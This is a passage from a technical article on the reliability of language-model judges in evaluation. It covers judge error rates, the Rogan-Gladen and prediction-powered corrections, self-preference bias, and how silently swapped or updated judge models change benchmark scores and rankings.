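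Average tau per question also rose, from 0.49 to 0.66, when GPT-4o only had to check the answers against a list of nuggets edited by human assessors. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what a good answer should contain. RAG tests with a fixed reference answer avoid some of this disagreement.

GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors here, although it was more lenient in the support study. With the same edited nuggets, it gave full credit in 27.2% of cases and the assessors in 35.6%. It also chose partial support far more often (18.7% against 6.6%), which counts for nothing in the main score. If partial support counted for half, as it does in the support study, the gap would shrink from 8.4 points to 2.4. How strict a judge seems can depend on how the framework converts its verdicts into scores.

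### Four judges and 23 systems

In *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), four judge models ranked 23 systems in almost the same order. The systems answered 74 questions, some requiring a complete court ruling, from Brazilian examinations for prospective court judges. The judge models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the examiners' official rubrics.

Pires and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure agreement among the judges' rankings. W works for more than two rankings and runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and here it was 0.984. For pairs of judges, Kendall's tau ranged from 0.897 to 0.945, so the two judges that differed most ranked about 13 of the 253 pairs of systems in opposite order.

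| Answering system | Judge: GPT-5.1 | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: Gemini 3 Pro | Judge: Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.45 | 7.29 | 7.43 | 6.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.89 | 6.74 | 6.97 | 6.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.06 | 6.60 | 6.49 | 5.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.04 | 4.70 | 4.90 | 3.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.97 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 3.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.86 | 1.81 | 2.13 | 1.46 |

Neither the score levels nor the gaps between systems transferred from one judge to another. Over all 23 systems, the average score was 4.76 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and about 4.04 with GPT-5.1. Among the systems being judged, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.1 by 0.39 points with one judge and by 0.94 with two others. Systems with close scores could also swap ranks when the judge changed, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 did with Kimi K2.5.

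Conditions were favourable for agreement, since all four judges were strong models, the rubrics specified how to award points, and the systems' average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97. The tasks were legal writing rather than RAG, though an official rubric does a similar job to a reference answer. No human graded the answers, so the study shows that the judges agreed with each other, not that their ranking was correct.

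### When the order transfers

A simple model explains how the order can survive when the level doesn't. Suppose a judge's average score for a system is

judge's score = a + b × human score + d + random error

where a is a shift that affects every system equally, b is a positive number that stretches or shrinks the gaps, and d is a bias for or against that particular system. The judge's rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers can produce both a and b. Neither changes the order. With enough questions the random error averages out, and the better system stays ahead if

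b × (human score of better system − human score of worse system) > d of worse system − d of better system

In the TREC example of two systems from one team, the assessors gave the better system 0.777 and the other 0.709, a gap of 0.068. GPT-4o scored the better system 0.069 higher than the assessors did, and the other 0.152 higher. If b is 1, the difference in bias is 0.083, which is larger than the gap, so GPT-4o ranked the weaker system first. If the better system had led by 0.20, the same bias would have left it ahead.

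Systems with close scores are the most likely to swap ranks when the judge changes. In the Magis-Bench results, the GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro rankings of all 23 systems had a tau of 0.905. The nine systems ranked 9th to 17th had average scores within 0.6 points of each other. Among these nine, tau was only about 0.5, and pairs of them made up 9 of the 12 pairs on which the two judges disagreed. The high tau for all 23 systems therefore comes mainly from pairs with widely separated scores.

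Model judges can also agree less with humans about the top of a ranking than about the ranking as a whole. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) ranked search systems using model verdicts and found less agreement with human rankings when it gave more weight to the top places, which are the ones that matter to someone choosing the best system.

A wide gap doesn't guarantee that the order will transfer if the judge and the humans use different criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses that users had already voted on. They predicted that the median tau between the judges' and the users' rankings of nine systems would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reached 0.89, while GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17.

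More comparisons would probably not have corrected Luna's ranking. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of systems in which users had fairly clearly preferred one system to the other. For 16 of these pairs, Luna did not reliably reproduce the users' choice at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. In the model above, this suggests a problem with d rather than with random error. The votes recorded users' preferences, not factual correctness, so judges may do better when they have a reference answer. Preferences are especially hard for judge models to reproduce. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, the rank correlation between judge models and human panels was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often reordered the systems.

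How much a ranking changes with the judge also depends on the metric. When *Omni-Persona* (2026) changed the judge for 11 models, the ranking by its overall accuracy score changed little, but the ranking by recall on answerable questions changed more.

Developers can also create a bias by using the judge to build the system. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier work in which UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade search results, became unreliable under this kind of circularity. For example, if a team uses GPT-4o both to select prompts or passages and to score the answers, the system may gain points that another judge or a human wouldn't give it. A rival system built without GPT-4o wouldn't gain those points, so another judge may rank the two systems differently even if the first system's lead is large.

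## Judge error rates and what correction can restore

A judge that marks each answer correct or incorrect can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Anyone who knows these two rates can calculate how far a reported score is from the true one, and sometimes recover the true score.

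### From true accuracy to the reported score

Suppose a share θ (theta) of a system's answers is correct. The judge accepts q₁ of those, and it also wrongly accepts 1 − q₀ of the incorrect answers. The pass rate it reports is

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = J × θ + (1 − q₀), where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

J is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. If the judge has the same error rates on two systems X and Y, the term 1 − q₀ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

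p(X) − p(Y) = J × (θ(X) − θ(Y))

The reported gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by J. In the model from the previous section (a + b × human score), a is 1 − q₀ and b is J.

The table applies the formula to two systems. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, so J is 0.85. Judge B rarely rejects a correct answer (sensitivity 0.98) but accepts 40% of incorrect ones (specificity 0.60), so J is 0.58.

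| System | True accuracy | Score from Judge A | Score from Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.780 | 0.864 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.695 | 0.806 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.058 |

For example, Judge A scores X at 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.780. Both judges score X higher than Y. But if one team tests X with Judge A and another tests Y with Judge B, the weaker system, Y, appears better, with a score of 0.806 to X's 0.780.

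The same judge can also overrate one system and underrate another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw score is too high when true accuracy is below (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when it is above. This threshold is 0.67 for Judge A and 0.95 for Judge B. Judge A therefore slightly underrates both systems here, but it would overrate a system that got half its answers right.

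A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. If X and Y answer separate random sets of questions, a perfect judge needs about 142 questions per system for the gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Judge A needs about 204 and Judge B about 313.

### When error rates depend on the system

These results assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on both systems. Suppose instead that Y's wrong answers are unusually convincing, so that Judge B's specificity falls to 0.30 on Y alone. Y's score becomes 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.896, while X still has 0.864. Y now wrongly ranks above X, even though the same judge scored both systems. This happens whenever Judge B's specificity on Y is below about 0.41.

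If the error rates differ, the reported gap becomes

p(Y) − p(X) = J × (θ(Y) − θ(X)) + θ(Y) × Δq₁ − (1 − θ(Y)) × Δq₀

where J is the judge's value on X, and Δq₁ and Δq₀ are its sensitivity and specificity on Y minus those on X. In the example, the true difference contributes −0.058 and the lower specificity contributes 0.30 × 0.30 = +0.090, for a total of +0.032.

Much smaller differences can mislead a team that compares two versions of one product. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. A new version raises true accuracy from 63% to 65%, but the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the new version's answers. Measured accuracy then falls by 0.25 points instead of rising by 2. Adding test questions would only make the team more confident in the wrong result.

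A judge's error rates differ between systems partly because the systems make different kinds of mistakes. If one shop assistant's wrong answers are mostly off topic and another's give the wrong number of days for a refund, a judge will probably catch more of the first assistant's mistakes. Style can also affect sensitivity, as with the evaluators in Godbole and Jia's study that tended to reject heavy paraphrases.

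A judge may also favour its own model's answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked them. Every judge showed this bias, including some whose answers were among the weakest, but its size varied substantially between judges. Answer quality did not explain the bias.

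A judge that scores its own answers highly may be right, so it is important to compare its ratings with other judges' ratings of the same answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer. Earlier results were less uniform than the medical study's. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a positive bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and a negative bias in Llama 3 8B.

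The preference can extend to other models in the judge's family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared pairs of answers written by other models. The table shows the average share of support each family's answers received, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

| Family of the answering model | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
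|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

The advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. It remained after adjustments for quality and length, and including human judgments of the answers didn't reduce it either. Familiarity may be part of the cause. The judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This is a correlation, so predictability may not cause the preference.

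These experiments measured preferences between answers, so the effect on correctness scores may well be smaller. But if an effect of this size raised Judge B's acceptance rate for Y's answers by 6.7 percentage points, Y would score 0.873 and overtake X. The same increase with Judge A would bring Y to 0.762, still behind X.

Studies disagree on how much judges favour longer answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards answers padded with filler was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax, a stronger judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and two other judges favoured padded answers, Claude favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All the judges in that study correctly preferred the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off. But in *Reliability without Validity*, the bias was below 0.011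 for all 21 judges on one benchmark. The studies measured bias in different ways, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Newer judges may be less sensitive to length, but a team comparing a concise system with a wordy one should still test its own judge.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Medical screening has the same problem, because the share of people who test positive isn't the share who are ill. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction, which solves the pass-rate equation for θ:

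θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For system X, Judge B's score of 0.864 becomes (0.864 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.58 = 0.80, and Judge A's score of 0.780 becomes (0.780 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.80. The raw scores were 8.4 points apart, but the corrected ones are identical. If the error rates are right, the correction restores both the level of each score and the gap between systems.

Correcting with the wrong error rates can make a comparison worse. When Judge B's specificity on Y is 0.30, Y's raw score is 0.896. Correcting this score with the rates measured on X gives 0.855, so Y's false lead grows from 3.2 points to 5.5. Correcting it with the rates measured on Y gives the true score, (0.896 + 0.30 − 1) / 0.28 = 0.70.

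In practice, a team has to estimate the rates from a calibration set, answers that both humans and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty in these estimates when they calculate the variance of the corrected score:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. Suppose a team has 1,000 test answers from X and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. Judge B's raw score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.864 ± 0.021, which looks precise but excludes the true value of 0.80. The corrected score is 0.80 ± 0.062. For Judge B on Y, where J is only 0.28, the interval widens to 0.70 ± 0.136.

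The team could instead skip the judge and have humans label 200 random answers from X. That would give 0.80 ± 0.055, which is more precise than Judge B's corrected score and only slightly less precise than Judge A's (± 0.052). Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the corrected judge to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited test answers. None of seven judges met their condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot preferences.

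Lee and colleagues also tested whether the correction restores the order of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena. They repeatedly split the data at random, using 10% for calibration and the rest for testing. In a further test of GPT-4.1, they calibrated on 40%. The table shows how often the full ranking matched the one from users' votes.

| Judge | Calibration share | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
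| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

A correction that uses the same error rates for every system can't change their order, because it subtracts the same number from each score and then divides by the same J. The rankings could change here only because the estimated rates differed between chatbots. Correcting with these separate estimates improved the rankings from judges whose raw rankings were poor. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already good, and the noise from a small calibration set outweighed the benefit of the correction. With a larger calibration set, the correction improved its ranking.

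For a scale with more than two grades, Lee and colleagues replace the two rates with a table that shows, for each correct grade, how often the judge gives each possible grade. A three-level scale has six rates to estimate, so it needs more labels. With claim counting, the two-rate formula can correct precision if the rates describe verdicts on individual claims. It can't correct for an answer that was badly split into claims, and F1 needs a more complicated correction because it is not a simple proportion.

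Correction also assumes that the human labels are right. If they aren't, the estimated rates measure agreement with the annotator instead of correctness, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Suppose a perfect judge scores system X and the annotator mislabels 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. The judge's specificity would appear to be 0.69, and the corrected score would be 0.74, the share of answers the annotator accepts, instead of the true 0.80. Two teams whose annotators follow different rubrics can therefore still get different scores after correction.

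A judge's error rates may vary even within one system's answers, for example between short and long ones. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for each group and combining the corrected scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a different estimator that incorporates the judge's error rates and can also let them vary between groups.

### Prediction-powered inference

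Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels, but it doesn't divide by J. It measures how much the judge's average differs from the human average on a labelled sample, then adjusts the judge's average on all the answers by that amount:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + (human average − judge's average on the labelled answers)

Suppose Judge B accepts 89.6% of 1,000 answers from Y. Annotators label a random 200 of them and find 70% correct, while the judge accepts 90% of the same 200. The corrected estimate is 0.896 + (0.70 − 0.90) = 0.696, close to the true 0.70.

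A variant called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight, λ (lambda), that depends on how informative they are:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

When the judge scores many more answers than the annotators do, the best weight λ is roughly θ(1 − θ) × J / [p(1 − p)]. If the judge is useless (J = 0), λ is 0 and the estimate is the human average, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula would divide by zero.

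PPI needs labelled answers from the system under test, or from a system with the same accuracy and the same judge error rates. Suppose a team labels only Y's answers, and Judge B has its original error rates, which are the same for X and Y. The judge overrates Y by 0.106, so the team subtracts 0.106 from both scores. Y gets the correct 0.70, but X gets 0.758 instead of 0.80, so the gap is 0.058 instead of 0.10. The team could have reused Y's labels with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which requires only the error rates to match, not the accuracies. If the error rates also differ, reusing the labels is unsafe with either method.

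### PPI in two RAG evaluations

ARES uses PPI to correct its small judge models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested it on nine mock RAG systems with success rates from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 points. ARES used one set of 300 human labels for all nine systems, while the comparison method used only human labels, 150 per system or 1,350 in total. ARES ranked the systems more accurately, with a Kendall's tau 0.08 higher on average.

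PPI improved the rankings only slightly. It raised tau in 8 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other 4. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and each improvement put one more pair in the right order. Adding the same correction to all nine scores would not change their order, so a uniform correction cannot explain the gain.

The mock systems were also a favourable test of shared labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built all nine by mixing good and bad examples from the same datasets in different proportions, so the judge's error rates were probably similar across them. Those rates may differ more between real systems. The rankings measured context relevance and answer relevance, not factual correctness.

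In a separate test of faithfulness, ARES estimated that 47.8% of the answers in one dataset were faithful, when the true figure was 45.8%. Its judge was right on only 62.5% of individual answers. PPI can therefore estimate the average accurately even with a poor judge, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts.

A French study shows that a judge may add little. In *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025) evaluated Alban, an assistant that helps an investment fund examine companies it might buy. They asked it 121 questions about one company's documents, 20 times each. Humans labelled a sample of the answers, and GPT-4o judged all of them. The evaluation covered whether each answer stayed on topic and whether the cited sources supported each sentence, but not whether the answers matched a reference.

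The annotators rated 32% of answers to questions about information technology as entirely on topic, while GPT-4o gave that rating to about twice that share. The PPI++ estimates were close to the human ones. The table shows how many human labels would have been needed to match their precision without a judge.

| Property and subject | Agreement between GPT-4o and humans | Human labels used | Equivalent number of human labels |
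|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, finance | 69% | 29 | 32.0 |
| Relevance, information technology | 50% | 30 | 30.0 |
| Relevance, human resources | 59% | 29 | 29.0 |
| Source support, finance | 79% | 140 | 155.6 |
| Source support, information technology | 80% | 141 | 141.6 |
| Source support, human resources | 88% | 139 | 162.4 |

GPT-4o's 791 verdicts on relevance in finance added about as much information as three extra human labels, and its 325 verdicts on relevance in human resources added none. PPI++ corrected GPT-4o's inflated scores, but relied almost entirely on the human labels to do so.

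Martinon and colleagues then simulated better judges for source support in finance. A judge would have to agree with humans 93% of the time to reduce the margin of error from 7 points to 4. The 140 human labels would then give as precise an estimate as 375 would without a judge. Writing a prompt that reaches 93% agreement could take longer than labelling more answers. They tested only one judge, so another model or prompt might have done better.

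PPI can also correct significance tests, which could otherwise show a judge's bias as a real difference between systems. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), tests with this correction kept their false-positive rate close to the intended level on real judge data.

### Correction with the wrong error rates

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) compared these corrections on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler checked their verdicts against the exam's answer key, using a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

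The judges' error rates in biology depended heavily on which model had answered.

| Judge | Answering model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 0.746 | 0.348 | 0.094 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 0.988 | 0.395 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 4 | Gemma 3 | 0.746 | 0.435 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 4 | Qwen 2.5 | 0.975 | 0.553 | 0.528 |

Both judges accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but only three quarters of Gemma 3's. Family preference can't explain this, because Gemma 4 also rejected more correct answers from its own family than from Qwen. Given these rates and the models' true accuracies, the pass-rate formula predicts that Gemma 3 will appear to trail Qwen by about 16 points when Mistral Large is the judge and 12 when Gemma 4 is, although Gemma 3 was actually ahead by 4.8 points.

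Fiedler estimated the accuracy gap between Gemma 3 and Qwen in several ways. Shared Rogan-Gladen used labels only for Qwen's answers and applied the resulting error rates to both models. Separate Rogan-Gladen used each model's own error rates, which took twice as many labels. PPI++ also used labels for each model's answers, but on half the calibration questions, so it used the same total number of labels as the shared correction. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

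| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw scores | Shared Rogan-Gladen | Separate Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 | +0.137 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
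| Law, Mistral Large | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | −0.056 | +0.010 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.023 | +0.055 |

In biology, the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error worse. Sharing the rates divides the raw gap by Qwen's J, which for Mistral Large gives −0.127 / 0.382, or about −0.33. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.493 to −0.194, so a team that relied on it would have been confident that the wrong model was better.

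Separate Rogan-Gladen used the right kind of labels, but J for Gemma 3 was too small. With Mistral Large, the confidence interval for J included zero, and the interval for the gap ran from −0.635 to +0.528. This result no longer gives false confidence in a wrong answer, but the interval is too wide to help choose a model.

Only PPI++ got the sign of the gap right in biology, but it estimated a gap about three times too large. Doubling its labels changed the estimates only slightly, to +0.142 and +0.133. Three of the four PPI++ confidence intervals in biology excluded the true gap. A likely reason is that PPI++ relied mostly on the calibration questions, where Gemma 3's lead may have been larger by chance. The formula for λ would give Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma 3 a weight of only about 0.08.

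The mathematics results show that a shared correction can mislead even when error rates are similar. The confidence intervals for the difference in J between the two models included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction put Qwen significantly ahead when the models were practically tied. When the true gap is close to zero, small differences in error rates can easily make one model look better than the other.

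A judge can also get the gap between two models right while scoring both very inaccurately. In law, Mistral Large's raw gap of +0.025 almost matched the true one, but it scored Gemma 3 at 72.3% and Qwen at 69.8%, when their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. It overrated both by 39 points, and the errors happened to cancel. In engineering, Gemma 4 underrated both models by about 15 points and also got the gap right by chance.

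Fiedler's simulations separated the effects of a weak judge from those of unequal error rates. With a J of 0.3 on one model and a true gap of 5 points, the shared correction became less accurate as J on the other model rose. Once the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was worse than using the raw scores. PPI++ with separate labels stayed comparatively stable. Fiedler recommends PPI++ with separate labels when J is moderate or high for both models, and advises caution about every estimate when J is low.

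These were exam answers, not RAG answers, and the judges had neither a reference answer nor retrieved passages. A judge with a reference answer will often do better. GPT-4's acceptance rates in the 2023 study of question answering described earlier give a J of 0.76. The size of Fiedler's errors therefore may not carry over to RAG, but the algebra does. If a team corrects one system's score with error rates from another, the remaining error is

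[θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀] / J

where θ is the accuracy of the system being corrected, Δq₁ and Δq₀ are its error rates minus those of the labelled system, and J belongs to the labelled system. Suppose the judge is 5 points more sensitive to the new system's answers, its specificity is unchanged and 80% of the answers are correct. The corrected score is then too high by 0.04 / J. That is 5 points with GPT-4's J of 0.76, and 7 points with a J of 0.56, which two of Godbole and Jia's evaluators had on answers from supplied passages.

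## Replacing the judge with another model or version

Sensitivity and specificity describe a single judge, so a team that replaces its judge has to measure them again. The team may not know it needs to, because an update to a hosted model or a framework can change the judge without anyone choosing a new one.

### How a judge changes unnoticed

Programs often refer to a hosted model by an alias instead of a dated version. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations* explains that the alias gpt-4-turbo-preview pointed to the version gpt-4-0125-preview. If a provider points an alias at a different version, scores can change even though the team's code has not.

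Providers also retire models. The table shows judges that users get by default or by copying sample code, and the plans OpenAI had announced for them by November 2026. The LangWatch default comes from LangWatch's *LLM Factual Match* as of May 2026.

| Software | Judge | Shutdown date | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEval (default) | GPT-5.4 | None announced | – |
| LangWatch, RAGAS factual correctness (default) | GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
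| Opik (default) | GPT-5-nano | December 11, 2026 | GPT-6 Luna |
| RAGAS, factual correctness (sample code) | GPT-4o mini | January 14, 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

Two teams that follow the recommendations can still end up with different judges. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A recommended model may also be a poor judge for a particular task, as GPT-6 Luna was in Han and Kim's study of chatbot preferences.

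Teams may have little time to test a replacement judge. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement, but it announced the GPT-4o mini shutdown only three months ahead.

Framework updates can change the judge too. DeepEval's *2026* (2026), a list of the year's changes to the software, includes several examples:

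- In April, DeepEval made GPT-5.4 the default judge.
- Until November, its RAGAS metrics used GPT-3.5 Turbo if the user didn't name a judge. They now use DeepEval's general default.
- A bug, fixed in March, made DeepEval use its default GPT model even when the user had selected Amazon Bedrock. It gave no warning.
- In August, DeepEval reworded several prompts and warned that borderline verdicts might shift slightly.

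Two colleagues could also run the same DeepEval script with different judges if their computers have different settings. According to DeepEval's *OpenAI*, if the code doesn't name a model, DeepEval uses the one in the OPENAI_MODEL_NAME setting, or GPT-5.4 if that setting is empty.

DeepEval stores the results of its G-Eval metric to avoid repeating work. Before a fix in November, it could wrongly reuse an old score after the user had tightened the rubric.

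### Old and new versions on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect of replacing a judge with a newer version. They took 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences and had old and new versions of three open models score them with the same prompt and settings. They used downloaded copies of the models, so no provider could alter a judge during the experiment.

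The table shows results for 220 proposals with Qwen and Gemma and 300 with Mistral. The change in the average is measured in standard deviations (SDs) of the scores, and a positive number means the new version is more lenient. Kendall's tau for a repeated judge compares two runs of the same version, so it shows how much the order changes by chance.

| Replacement | Change in average (SDs) | Tau, old judge repeated | Tau, new judge repeated | Tau, old and new | Share of top 30% that changed |
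|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | +0.33 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | −0.11 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | +0.45 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 59% |

Newer judges weren't consistently stricter. Qwen and Mistral became more lenient, and Gemma's small change could be due to chance. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. This problem is more serious than the one visible in its average score.

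Changing versions replaced 59% of Mistral's top 30%. A random selection would replace about 70%, so the two versions agreed only slightly better than chance. But the old version was already unreliable, since running it twice changed 38% of its own top 30%. With so many equal scores, the result also depends on how the analysis breaks ties. Zhang and Yang's later comparison with repeated runs implies a change of about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma.

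### Why a conversion formula can't repair every change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score with a simple model:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

The z values are the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, and the w values are the weights it gives them. The number b makes the judge more lenient or stricter overall, and g converts the total into a score. Each part can change:

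- If b changes, the origin of the scale moves and all totals rise or fall by the same amount.
- If the relative weights change, some answers swap places.
- If g becomes almost flat, different answers get the same score and the judge loses resolution.

Suppose a judge grades three RAG answers for accuracy and completeness, and the old version weights each at 0.5. The table shows the old version's scores and those of three possible replacements.

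| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Old judge | Origin moved by 0.1 | Weights changed to 0.8 and 0.2 | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

When the origin moves, adding 0.1 to every old score gives the new one. When the weights change, no formula can work from the old score alone, because it would have to turn 0.70 into both 0.88 and 0.52. When the judge loses resolution, a formula can predict every new score, but the prediction is useless because every new score is 0.80. This happened with Mistral, where one formula predicted the new scores with an average error of only 0.06 points.

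Zhang and Yang classify the difference in Qwen's scores as mainly a change of origin. Formulas fitted to 40 or 80 random proposals typically removed 76% to 81% of the difference in Qwen's average score. For Gemma, a formula fitted to 80 proposals typically removed only 25%.

Neither formula helped much with individual proposals. Even when fitted to all 220, a linear formula reduced the standard deviation of the differences between old and new scores only from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. Much of the remaining variation for Qwen was probably noise, because the differences for individual proposals had a correlation of only 0.25 between repeated runs. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so its two versions did judge many proposals differently.

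Gemma's average score changed little, but the new version lowered the scores of the weakest third of proposals by 0.80 SDs and raised those of the strongest third by 0.43. If two RAG systems differed as these two groups do, the gap between their scores would grow by 1.23 SDs, even though the judge's average would hardly change.

The new Gemma version was also the better judge. Its scores correlated at 0.59 with the human reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A team could reasonably switch to it, but the new scores wouldn't be comparable with the team's old ones.

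Switching to a different model family was usually more disruptive than updating within a family. Across 12 switches between families, average scores differed by up to 1.6 SDs and the median tau was 0.30.

### What went wrong with Mistral

Although the new Mistral version produced a valid score in all 252 calls of a check, it had trouble turning its assessment of a proposal into a number. It had no trouble reading the proposals. Its explanations were specific to each one, and when the prompt asked only for a list of defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones, which the old version had failed to do.

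On a smaller set of 48 proposals, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered the share with the most common score from 90% to 65%, but the scores were still much less spread out than the old version's. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, made little difference.

This could matter when choosing a type of correctness score. With a claim-counting metric, the judge gives separate verdicts and code calculates the score, so the metric might have kept working with a judge like this. Zhang and Yang didn't test claim counting, though, and a judge could just as easily develop a fault in splitting or checking claims.

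The fault also depended on the task. When the same models reviewed 48 short Python programs, half of which contained a deliberate bug, the new Mistral version gave no more than 31% of its scores to any one value and separated correct from faulty code almost as well as the old version. However, its average score was 0.79 SDs higher, while Qwen's barely changed. A team that uses one judge for several tasks therefore needs to test a replacement on each task.

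### The anchor test

An anchor set is a fixed set of answers that the old and new judges both score. Zhang and Yang used 48 proposals: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary ones. Their test takes about 200 calls and applies three rules in order:

1. Withhold the new judge if more than half its scores are the same number, or if its averages for clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SDs apart.
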